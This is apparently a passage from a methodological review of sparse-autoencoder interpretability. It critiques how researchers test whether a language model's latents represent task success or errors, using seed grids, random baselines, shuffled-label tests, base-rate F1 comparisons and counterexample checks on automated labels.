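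More training reduces the variation but does not remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2 percent of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. A dictionary trained on few tokens is therefore a poor test of whether a candidate feature recurs.

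Public dictionaries may not allow a comparison across seeds either. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Comparing those SAEs can test the effect of width or L0, but testing the effect of the seed would require new training runs.

### Random baselines and noisy scores

Researchers often defend a dictionary by citing its benchmark scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much these scores depend on learned directions. They trained SAEs in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values, and a third kind whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

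| Test | Baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The latents of ordinary SAEs may still be meaningful despite these results. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction leaves a decoder vector more room to learn than it seems to. The vector can add a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its start, so it could begin unrelated to an error direction and end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The other baselines also train whichever half they do not freeze. But good benchmark scores are clearly weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. A test of a candidate success latent should therefore repeat the same search on a frozen baseline. If that search also finds a latent with good recall in every domain, then finding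 one in the ordinary SAE is little evidence that the model has a domain-general success feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43 percent. An SAE could therefore have no latent for a concept that is rare in its training text, as task completion may be.

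In one control, seed stability separated real structure from noise better than label quality did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but automated labels could still score highly.

Benchmark scores also vary between evaluations of the same SAE. Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times, with a different seed each time. For probes with one latent, two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable on the older suite of five datasets, but by only 0.004 on the suite of 113. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class affects only that class. In one setting of this test, the required difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

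Results also vary with the training seed. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 metrics distinguished the designs with confidence, and on several others the best design was different for each seed. A small improvement in one run is therefore poor evidence that a new width or design represents success better.

Chanin's audit did not include absorption scores, because they diagnose a specific fault rather than measure overall quality. But Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption was more sensitive to the amount of training data than sparse probing was, and that SAEs trained on less data frequently had less absorption than the reference. If absorption of the error direction differs between two dictionaries, the researcher should first measure how much it varies when the same dictionary is scored again and when a dictionary is trained with the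 same settings but another seed.

### A protocol for repeating the analysis

A reasonable minimum is three widths, three L0 values at each width and three seeds for each combination, which makes 27 dictionaries. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours each on one A100 GPU. At that rate the grid would need 324 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on one GPU. The work then goes as follows:

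1. Fix the meaning of success, the test cases and the minimum recall and precision in each domain before looking at any dictionary in the grid.
2. Choose widths at least a factor of four apart, such as 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 for a small model.
3. At each width, use $c_{dec}$ and k-sparse probes to find a plausible L0, and include values below and above it.
4. Train each combination with several seeds on the same amount of text.
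5. In every dictionary, find the latent that best matches the candidate, and separately repeat the original search for the best success latent.
6. Report recall and precision by domain for every dictionary, including those where the search found nothing.

In step 5, matching shows whether the same latent recurs, while repeating the search shows whether the procedure usually finds a general latent, even if its direction changes. Reporting only the best dictionary would make a chance result look like a property of the model.

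Three seeds give only weak evidence that a latent reappears reliably. A latent that reappears in half of all runs has a 25 percent chance of reappearing in both of two further runs, but only a 3 percent chance of reappearing in all of five. It is therefore worth training extra seeds for the settings in which the researcher first found the candidate.

Small test sets also make it hard to detect small differences across the grid. With 50 cases in a domain, a recall of 80 percent has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a fall from 85 to 80 percent between two dictionary widths could easily be noise.

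### Matching latents by direction and by firing

Decoder cosines measure whether two latents add the same direction to the reconstruction. Co-firing measures whether they are active on the same tokens. If $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, a simple measure is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

The overlap between two latents is the number of inputs on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. It is 1 when they always fire together and 0 when they never do, and it is best calculated separately for each domain. For example, a candidate might fire on 90 Python exceptions and 90 wrong sums, while its match in another run fires on the same 90 sums but no exceptions. The pooled overlap is 0.5, which could describe many situations, but the overlap by domain is 0 in Python and 1 in arithmetic. If the decoder cosine is also close to 1,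 absorption in Python is the likely explanation.

The reverse pattern, with high co-firing and low cosine similarity, suggests that two latents respond to different properties of the same tokens. For example, at the end of a successful run, one latent might represent task completion and another might represent the closing punctuation.

Even a cosine threshold of 0.7, which both seed studies used, can mislead when the dictionaries have different widths. In the example at the start of this section, the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both $s$ and $w$. If a wider dictionary has separate latents for syntax errors and wrong answers, both would count as matches for the merged latent, although they are orthogonal to each other. The researcher should therefore also compare the matching latents with one another.

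### What the patterns suggest

| Where a general latent appears | Likely explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Only in small dictionaries | Merging in the small ones, or splitting in the large ones | Compare the narrow latents' decoder directions |
| Only at low L0 | Mixing of correlated concepts | Look for separate latents at a higher L0 |
| Only in large dictionaries | The concept is too rare for a small dictionary | Count its cases in the SAE's training text |
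| In one run | Chance, or one of many ways to divide a subspace | Train more seeds and test combinations of latents |
| In every dictionary | A shared concept, a shared cue or a shared bias | Test counterexamples and compare with a dense probe |

The pattern in the first row is the hardest to interpret because two opposite accounts predict it. As in the earlier test for splitting, the cosine between the narrow latents helps to distinguish the two accounts, and so do the narrow latents' cosines with the broad latent. The cosines with the broad latent would be about 0.95 for two kinds of error that share the direction $g$ from the earlier example, compared with 0.71 for the merged latent in this section.

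The code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet came from the smallest of three dictionaries, so it would be informative to compare it with latents in the two larger ones. If several of those latents each fire on some of the inputs that activate the original latent, their decoder directions could help show whether it merged different kinds of error or represented something those errors share.

Researchers shouldn't base a claim about the model on a latent that is general in only one training run, however good its examples look. The latent's direction may still be useful for a monitor, but they would need to validate that direction on new data, as with any other probe.

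A latent that is general throughout the grid has passed a demanding test, but the results from the 27 dictionaries are not independent, because all the dictionaries use the same activations, the same kind of loss and usually the same text. In the five-feature toy model, training that started at the correct solution moved away from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in a simplified setting that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. Different seeds can therefore converge on the same mixture of concepts.

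Latents can become more stable as L0, the number of active latents, moves away from the right value. In the GPT-2 experiments, lowering L0 from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable latents from 50 to 62 percent, but an L0 that is too low makes latents mix concepts. Choosing the settings with the most repeatable latents could therefore mean choosing those with the strongest bias.

All the dictionaries may also share the same scaling of the activations, and changing the seed would not reveal whether that choice harms feature recovery. In one synthetic experiment in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026), removing an uneven scaling of the inputs raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. In other experiments, where the features were sparse in the scaled coordinates, removing the scaling made recovery worse.

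More SAE runs cannot remove a bias they all share, but a dense probe trained on the other domains provides a separate check. If the probe's direction is similar to the candidate's decoder direction, that is evidence that the candidate isn't just a product of sparsity, although both directions could still reflect the same surface cue.

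## Checking a selected feature against base rates and completion cues

A latent that recurs in every dictionary may still detect something other than success. The usual way of finding candidates, contrastive selection, makes this likely. Researchers run labelled successes and failures through the model and the SAE, compare each latent's activity on the two groups, and keep the latent with the largest difference. This always returns a latent, even if none represents success. It also selects a latent that detects a surface cue over one that represents success whenever the cue separates the groups better.

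### How contrastive selection works

Researchers score the difference in several ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take each latent's highest activation in a text and rank latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They get similar results with AUROC and with the ratio of firing frequencies. For a failure latent, the simpler separation score is the share of failures on which the latent fires minus the share of successes on which it fires.

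*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used this score to find latents for whether a model recognises a name. To favour general latents, it scored each one separately on players, songs, cities and films, and ranked them by the lowest of the four scores. The same rule would suit success latents. Suppose one latent has separation scores of 0.60 in Python, 0.05 in arithmetic and 0.04 in web navigation, and another has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum and is the better candidate for a general latent. A low minimum doesn't rule out the first latent, since absorption could have kept it from firing in arithmetic and web navigation.

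Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect cues among the selected features. In their simplified model, a behaviour comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", while the behaviour varies over many directions. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks the activity along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a cue of strength 1 is reduced to 0.75. If the behaviour also has strength 1 but is spread over 100 directions, it contributes about 0.1 to each, and the penalty removes nearly all of it. They offer this as motivation, not as a proof about trained SAEs. The model fits success well, though, because problems can be solved in many ways, while the wording of completion cues such as "final answer" varies little.

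### Why the best of thousands needs a held-out test

Suppose a researcher has 100 successes, 100 failures and a dictionary of 16,384 latents that each fire at random on half of the cases. Each latent's separation score then has a standard error of 0.07, and the largest score will typically be about four standard errors, or 0.28. The latent with that score might fire on 64 failures and 36 successes, but the difference would disappear on new cases.

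The researcher should therefore make every choice, including the latent, the layer and the firing threshold, without using the set of problems on which the latent will be measured. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) chooses the layer separately within each of 50 training sets. Each of the eight candidate layers was chosen at least twice, and the most common choice was chosen 16 times. Someone who had picked the layer with the best test score would have mistaken some of this noise for signal.

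A held-out set shows how well the selected latent works. To find out whether the search itself did better than chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels:

1. Run the full search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the same search again, with the same filters and layers.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times.
4. Compare the real best score with the best scores from the shuffled runs.

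Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for latents that distinguish a small Qwen model's philosophical answers from its recipes and repair instructions. They compared the largest difference in average activation, 31.55, with the largest difference in each of 200 shuffles, which averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value. Comparing maxima matters because hundreds of latents in a large dictionary would each beat 95 percent of shuffles by chance. Cho and colleagues addressed the same problem by requiring a p-value below about two in a million for each of 24,576 latents in GPT-2. Only 307 correlated with correctness at that level. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single latent explained more than 6 percent of the variance, while linear probes explained over 35 percent.

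A test that covers several domains should shuffle labels within each domain. Suppose a model fails 70 of 100 Python tasks and 20 of 100 sums, and a latent fires on all Python text and nothing else. It fires on 70 of the 90 failures and 30 of the 110 successes, a separation of 0.51, although it carries no information about which Python tasks failed. Shuffling all the labels together would make this latent look highly significant. Shuffling within domains gives the same 0.51 every time, which shows that the score comes only from the difference in failure rates between domains.

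Neither precaution guards against a cue that correlates with success. The philosophical answers and the recipes differed in topic, vocabulary and prompt, and a latent that responded to any of these differences would have passed the shuffled-label test.

### The score for always giving the same answer

F1 also needs a comparison, because a classifier with no information can score well on it. If a share $p$ of all cases are failures, someone who labels every case a failure has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

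$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Labeling every case a failure gives an F1 score for detecting failures of 0.46 when 30 percent of cases are failures, 0.67 at 50 percent, 0.82 at 70 percent and 0.95 at 90 percent. With AUROC, any constant answer scores 0.5 regardless of the failure rate.

Tuning the threshold of a weak failure latent to maximize F1 can make matters worse, because the latent may end up flagging almost everything as a failure. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that when a classifier has no information, labeling everything positive gives the highest expected F1.

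### Code correctness latents in Gemma 2 2B

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for correctness latents using MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Gemma 2 2B wrote one program per problem, which counted as correct if it passed all three tests. The researchers used half the problems to select latents, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for analysis. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers, after excluding latents that fired on more than 2 percent of a general text sample.

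They selected two pairs of latents. For prediction, they took the latents with the largest t-statistics, which divide the difference in average activation by its standard error. For steering, they took the latents with the largest separation scores. The predictive latents gave these results, shown here with the F1 of always giving the same answer, which follows from the model's 29.9 percent pass rate but is not in the paper:

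| | "Incorrect" latent | "Correct" latent |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.362 |
| Recall | 0.985 | 0.828 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |
| F1 of always giving that answer | 0.824 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly and has no corresponding representation of correctness. They recommend using the "incorrect" latent as an alarm to flag programs that need review. But because the model fails 70.1 percent of the problems, flagging every program would give a slightly higher F1 than using the latent.

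The reported percentages all fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model failed 272 and passed 116. On that reconstruction, the "incorrect" latent flagged 268 of the 272 failures, but also 113 of the 116 correct programs. A developer who reviewed every flagged program would read 381 of the 388 and save almost no work.

The "correct" latent beats its own trivial score by 0.044. So if F1 shows any asymmetry once base rates are taken into account, it is in the opposite direction to the reported one. The AUROC values suggest little asymmetry. They also suggest that the latents carry some information, because 0.6 is about three standard errors above chance for a test set of this size. At the chosen threshold, however, the "incorrect" latent's predictions reflect hardly any of that information.

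Two further results are less convincing when compared with the trivial score, the F1 from always answering "incorrect". When the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1.4, making the model's choice of words more random, the "incorrect" latent's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that error detection is robust. But the trivial score would also be 0.986 if the model failed 97 percent of the problems at the higher temperature, and very random sampling does tend to break programs. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the latent scored 0.772. That model passes 38.4 percent of the problems, so the trivial score is 0.762. The latent could gain that small lead by flagging every failure and leaving just eight of the 149 correct programs unflagged. This is weak evidence that a mechanism for detecting errors survived instruction tuning.

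#### What the predictive latents could represent

Tahimic and Cheng read the latents at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so the latents cannot be responding to anomalies in that code or to good formatting that makes it look correct. Like the pre-generation probes described earlier, they can at best predict success, perhaps from the difficulty of the problem.

The evidence for what the latents mean is the tokens they promote. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which next tokens become more likely when the latent fires. For the "incorrect" latent, the top ten include several versions of "None" along with "SourceChecksum" and the Japanese word for "none". Tahimic and Cheng infer that the latent activates on null indicators and other irregular patterns. But the list shows what the latent makes the model more likely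 to write, which can differ from what makes the latent fire. The same objection applies to their description of the "correct" latent as activating on formatting tokens. Its list also contains an end-of-text marker and repeated Arabic letters, which aren't obviously related to either formatting or correctness.

Searching many latents can also produce high t-statistics by chance. The 26 layers have 16,384 latents each, or about 426,000 in total. If none of them carried any information, the largest of that many independent t-statistics would typically be about 4.7. The "incorrect" latent had a t-statistic of 5.68, which would be surprising by chance. The "correct" latent had 5.09, and the largest value in the search would be at least that high by chance about 7 percent of the time. The filter reduces the number of candidates, which makes both values harder to explain by chance. But the paper's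 formula takes its averages from nonzero activations and divides by the total number of samples, which inflates the statistic for latents that are often inactive. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search would account for both effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The separation scores are more doubtful. The selected latents scored 0.221 for correct code and 0.201 for incorrect code. For latents that fire on about half the prompts, the best score from noise alone would be between 0.19 and 0.23, depending on how many latents passed the filter.

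#### Steering and orthogonalization as separate evidence

The interventions used the second pair of latents, so they cannot show that the predictive pair represents correctness. Even for a single latent, predictive success is weak evidence of what changing the latent would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based only on observed activations do not generally determine the effect of an intervention, or even its sign. An intervention can move the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary prompts, and no amount of data from those prompts can show how the model responds to that change.

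Tahimic and Cheng added the "correct" steering latent's decoder direction to the activations. This fixed 4.04 percent of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones. In reconstructed counts, it fixed 11 programs and broke 17, so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110. The correction rate is significantly higher than the rate without steering, but the rate without steering is zero by definition, because the unsteered model writes the same program every time. Any disturbance that fixed a few programs could produce a significant difference, so a comparison with steering by the same amount in other directions is more useful.

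The steering latent for incorrect code failed more visibly. It made the model repeat the digit 8, and the tokens it promotes are mostly versions of "eight". We would expect roughly this result if the search had picked a latent by chance.

Orthogonalization had a much larger effect. It edits every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model can no longer write along a chosen direction. Removing the "correct" steering direction broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, while removing a control direction broke 19.0 percent, a difference too large to be noise. However, the broken outputs were often comments or empty strings, and the candidate latent promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Gemma needs this direction to write Python in this format, but it doesn't distinguish writing correct code from writing any code.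 The control was also a single latent from layer 1, while the candidate came from layer 16. Several active latents from layer 16 would have been a fairer comparison.

Removing the control direction also fixed 5.5 percent of the incorrect programs, more than steering towards "correct" did. The interventions differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that an arbitrary change to the model can fix programs at about the rate reported for steering.

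### Reward labels and the shape of a finished answer

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find latents for good reasoning, using reinforcement learning rewards as labels. They started from a public pool of model-written solutions, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good and those with 0.5 or less as bad. After removing very short, repetitive and mostly non-English texts, they kept 1,000 of each. The good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the bad ones.

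They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for these solutions. The reward affected only the choice of data and did not appear in the loss. To measure how well the SAE separated the classes, they used the silhouette score. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to its own class and $b$ its average distance to the other. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

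The average score over all examples is near 0 when the classes overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. With all 16,384 latents, it was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the latents that individually separated the classes and used UMAP to map the examples into a few dimensions, and the score rose to 0.79.

They acknowledge that the 0.79 score comes from choosing latents that separate the classes and then measuring the separation on the same examples, which produces a high score almost regardless of what the latents represent. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a generic SAE for the same layer, trained without the rewards. It scored 0.01 with all its latents. None of them passed the selection threshold, and an embedding of the 50 that differed most between the classes scored 0.02. The 0.02 is the fairer comparison with 0.79, since both scores come after selection.

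Nagilla and colleagues attribute the 0.79 to fitting the curated data. They trained their SAE for only 500 steps, on the same examples they used to evaluate it. The generic SAE used as a control had not seen the selected solutions, but it had also trained on ordinary text, so the comparison can't show whether the filtering mattered. They suggest testing this by training another SAE with the same recipe on unfiltered solutions.

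They also trained simple classifiers on the text, without activations. TF-IDF, in the table, represents a text by its words and phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full text, by TF-IDF | 0.84 |
| Text without digits | 0.85 |
| Text without answer and structure cues | 0.83 |
| Only length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
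| Only length | 0.60 |

Among the good solutions, 99 percent put a final answer in a box, compared with 69 percent of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed their reasoning block, compared with 83 percent of the bad ones. Based on the boxing rates, a rule that labels every boxed solution good would have an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for labeling every solution good. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects solution completeness, meaning whether the model produced a full, well-formed answer.

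The controls show that wording and form can separate the classes fairly well. "Mostly completeness" slightly overstates the table's results, because the text classifier hardly got worse when the answer cues were removed, and the score for the three structural cues has an uncertainty of 0.20. The remaining words could reflect the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the reasoning. Repeating the analysis on only the solutions with a boxed answer would help, and would leave roughly 990 good and 690 bad ones. The paper gives no AUROC for the selected latents, so it isn't clear whether they add any information beyond the text.

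A completeness latent could still be interesting, because "the task is finished" is one of the meanings of success distinguished earlier. A latent that tracked it in mathematics, code and shopping would be general in that sense. But it would be a poor monitor for correct answers, because it would also activate when an agent presents a wrong answer neatly.

### Buggy and patched Java functions

Comparing a buggy function with its patched version removes many differences in topic and difficulty. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used 740 such pairs from three datasets. For each latent, they averaged the absolute difference in activation between the buggy and patched versions, then kept the $k$ latents with the largest averages. They trained a random forest on these latents to tell buggy code from patched code.

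The best F1 was 0.89 on a set of recent bugs from GitHub, using SAEs for Google's Gemma. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source projects, the SAEs for GPT-2 small reached 0.76. On a set of artificially inserted bugs, the best score was 0.67, also with the Gemma SAEs. Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" scores 0.67. The result on inserted bugs only matches that score, while the other two clearly exceed it. The GitHub set has only 90 bugs, which leaves about 36 functions in the test set. If the researchers chose the layer and $k$ by the score on those functions, 0.89 is probably too high.

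Because the selection uses absolute differences, it doesn't require a latent to be more active on buggy code. A latent whose activation rises after half the repairs and falls after the other half can rank first. Such latents may detect that something in the code changed. One of the paper's examples is a GPT-2 latent that fires around the code that assembles a web address, where the bug was. Both versions of the function assemble an address, so the latent may mark a place where bugs are likely, whether or not there is one.

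Melo and colleagues also tested classifiers on datasets other than the one they were trained on, and found that they transferred reasonably well, with some losses. All three datasets consist of Java functions before and after a repair, so the result is evidence for a signal shared across Java projects. Whether that signal extends to Python, or to failures outside code such as a wrong sum or a failed booking, remains open. The classifier was also a random forest using many latents, so it could rely on one latent for missing null checks and another for faulty loops, even if no single latent represents bugs in general.

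The paper warns that the classifiers may be using superficial patterns, since SAEs trained on randomly initialised models can also produce latents that look interpretable. A useful control would add pairs in which a programmer rewrote a working function without changing what it does. If the classifier also labels the older version buggy in these pairs, it has learned something about edits.

### Controls for a candidate success latent

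In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) built such controls into their search for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They used eight datasets with separate portions for discovery, validation and testing, and presented each question in three prompt templates and several answer orders. They scored every latent for its dependence on the letter of the correct answer, the template, the answer order and the text, then converted each score to a percentile among the latents tested. A latent passed only if none of its percentiles exceeded 80.

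By this standard, 95.5 percent of the latents chosen by HalluSAE, an earlier method for predicting hallucinations, failed. For comparison, if the four scores were independent, $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 percent, of all latents would fail, and more would fail if the worst of several datasets counted. HalluSAE's latents still look unusually dependent on such artifacts, but less so than the 95.5 percent figure alone suggests. Percentiles also can't show that a latent is clean, because if every latent in the dictionary depended heavily on the template, about four fifths would still pass that part of the screen.

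A candidate feature should also predict success better than simple baselines that use no activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compared probes with TF-IDF on the problem text when predicting success on coding tasks. The probe scored higher for one model (0.91 to 0.86), and TF-IDF scored higher for another (0.83 to 0.81). The model's own confidence is another useful baseline. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found correctness information in all six code models it tested, but its probes had no consistent advantage over confidence.

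The following controls cover the most common cues. Researchers should apply each one separately in every domain, because the same latent can respond to different cues in different domains.

- Length: train a classifier on the number of tokens alone, then compare successes and failures of similar length. Di Cicco also subtracted from each activation whatever a linear function of prompt length could predict. The AUROC for code correctness fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone scored 0.657. This removes linear effects only.
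- Completeness: compare right and wrong answers that are all finished. Then cut correct solutions off before the final answer, and check whether the latent treats them as failures.
- Format: as with dense probes, test with matched templates and then with an unseen one. Give some wrong answers a box and a confident closing line, and remove both from some right ones.
- Difficulty: sample several attempts at each problem and compare the right ones with the wrong ones, reading the latent after the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds the problem fixed in another way, by inserting an error into an otherwise identical context. Its probes could still use the altered digits, so it also tests them on a type of error left out of training.
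- Error vocabulary: include successes that mention errors, such as a unit test that correctly expects an exception, and failures that don't, such as a program that silently returns the wrong number. If the latent fires on 80 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second, it is mainly detecting words like "error" and "exception".

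## Testing automated labels with counterexamples

A dictionary with thousands of latents is too large to read by hand, so researchers often first see a candidate through a label that a language model wrote, such as "errors" or "task completion", usually with a score. Neither the label nor the score is good evidence that the latent is general, because both depend on passages that resemble the latent's own examples. A better test is to write texts on which the latent's activation will differ from what the label implies if the label is wrong.

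### How a language model labels and scores a latent

To label a latent, a program runs the model on a large body of text and collects passages on which the latent fires. A labelling model then writes a short description of what the passages share. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used 10 million tokens of text and showed the labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, taken from across the latent's range of activity, with the active tokens highlighted. Other pipelines show only the strongest examples. A sample prompt in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains news passages with markers around phrases such as "said in a statement", followed by the latent's activity on individual tokens.

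A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activity on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In detection, the model identifies the passages in which the latent fires. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use detection or fuzzing.

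### How examples from one domain produce a general label

Suppose a latent fires only on Python error reports, and the labelling model calls it "errors". The detection test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random passages that do not. All 50 activating passages contain an error, and perhaps one of the random passages does too. The label "errors" then gives the right prediction for 99 of the 100 passages, and the accurate label, "Python error reports", for all 100. If the researcher replaces the random passages with wrong sums and failed bookings, "errors" gives the right prediction for only 50 passages, while the accurate label remains right for all 100.

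*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this pattern high recall and low precision, and gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label will probably omit that condition and still get a perfect score. Recall and precision here describe the label, which covers all the latent's firings but also many other texts. The latent therefore has high precision and low recall for the labelled concept. The paper also reports an informal check that compared latents' firings with search patterns made from a sample of their labels. About half the labels matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

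A label alone may reveal little about what a latent detects. Neuronpedia, an online directory of latents, gives the label "code assignment errors" to latent 101224 in an SAE with 131,072 latents for layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The label, written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, could refer to faulty assignments of values to variables, mistakes in programming homework or wrong billing codes. The latent might also fire on any code that assigns an error message to a variable, whether or not something has gone wrong.

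The page lists no activating passages that would settle the question. It does give the latent's firing rate, which is 0.057 percent of tokens, or about one in 1,750. The ten tokens that the latent promotes most include "dfs", "TEMP" and the Korean word for "president". None of the ten has an obvious connection with errors, and all score about 0.06, so they are weak evidence for any interpretation. Someone who searched the directory for error latents would find this one, but would have to test each reading of the label on new text.

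*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested two other Neuronpedia labels in this way. One latent's label was about web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it, and it responded instead to code in Dart, a programming language. Another latent, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper presents these cases to show the advantage of its own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such mistakes are.

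### How parts of one concept get unrelated labels

The labelling model usually receives the examples for one latent at a time. If a dictionary has split an error concept, the model might label one latent "Python error reports", another "numbers after an equals sign" and another "web server responses". All three labels could score well, but a search for "error" would find only the first. Absorption can also cause a search to miss an error latent. A general error latent that no longer fires on Python exceptions might get the label "apologies and corrections", because those are the examples that remain.

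*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple case from an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Latent 13143 fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and latent 13256 fired on "state". Each label fitted its latent's examples. An expert had to compare the two sets of examples to see that the first latent seemed to cover words beginning with "sta" except "state".

Three experts used the paper's software to look for such pairs and found 18 to 57 latents with arbitrary splits in the whole dictionary. These small numbers are weak evidence that splitting is rare. By default, the software showed only pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.40, and latents for errors in different domains may have a lower cosine. Each expert also labelled only about a hundred latents by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions labelled the rest. On the latents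 used for evaluation, these extrapolated labels had an average F1 of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with at least 0.60 for the hand-assigned labels.

Kim and colleagues also tried classifying latents by scores alone. The reference labels described some latents as having no coherent pattern, and this approach classified 58 percent of them as well explained. The figure probably overstates the problem with scores, because the default threshold was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that random guessing would get. One author produced the reference labels with help from a language model, so they are not an independent ground truth.

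### What a high score leaves out

A label can predict the known firings well even if the latent misses many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these misses without labels. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

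In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The generated texts are unlikely to explain the low sensitivity. Human judges who did not know which texts had failed to activate the latents rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 percent of real activating passages. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million, as one would expect if wider dictionaries have more absorption.

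This method can find gaps within a domain, but it cannot show that a latent is general. If all 15 passages are Python error reports, the ten new texts will be Python error reports too, and a latent that doesn't activate on any other kind of error can have a sensitivity of 1. To test generality, the new texts have to keep the meaning and change the surface form.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels across languages and scripts. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while every word stays the same. Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, then checked whether each latent also fired on the Serbian version. Latents failed to fire up to four times as often on the Serbian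 version as on an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin script, but the labels did not indicate either difference.

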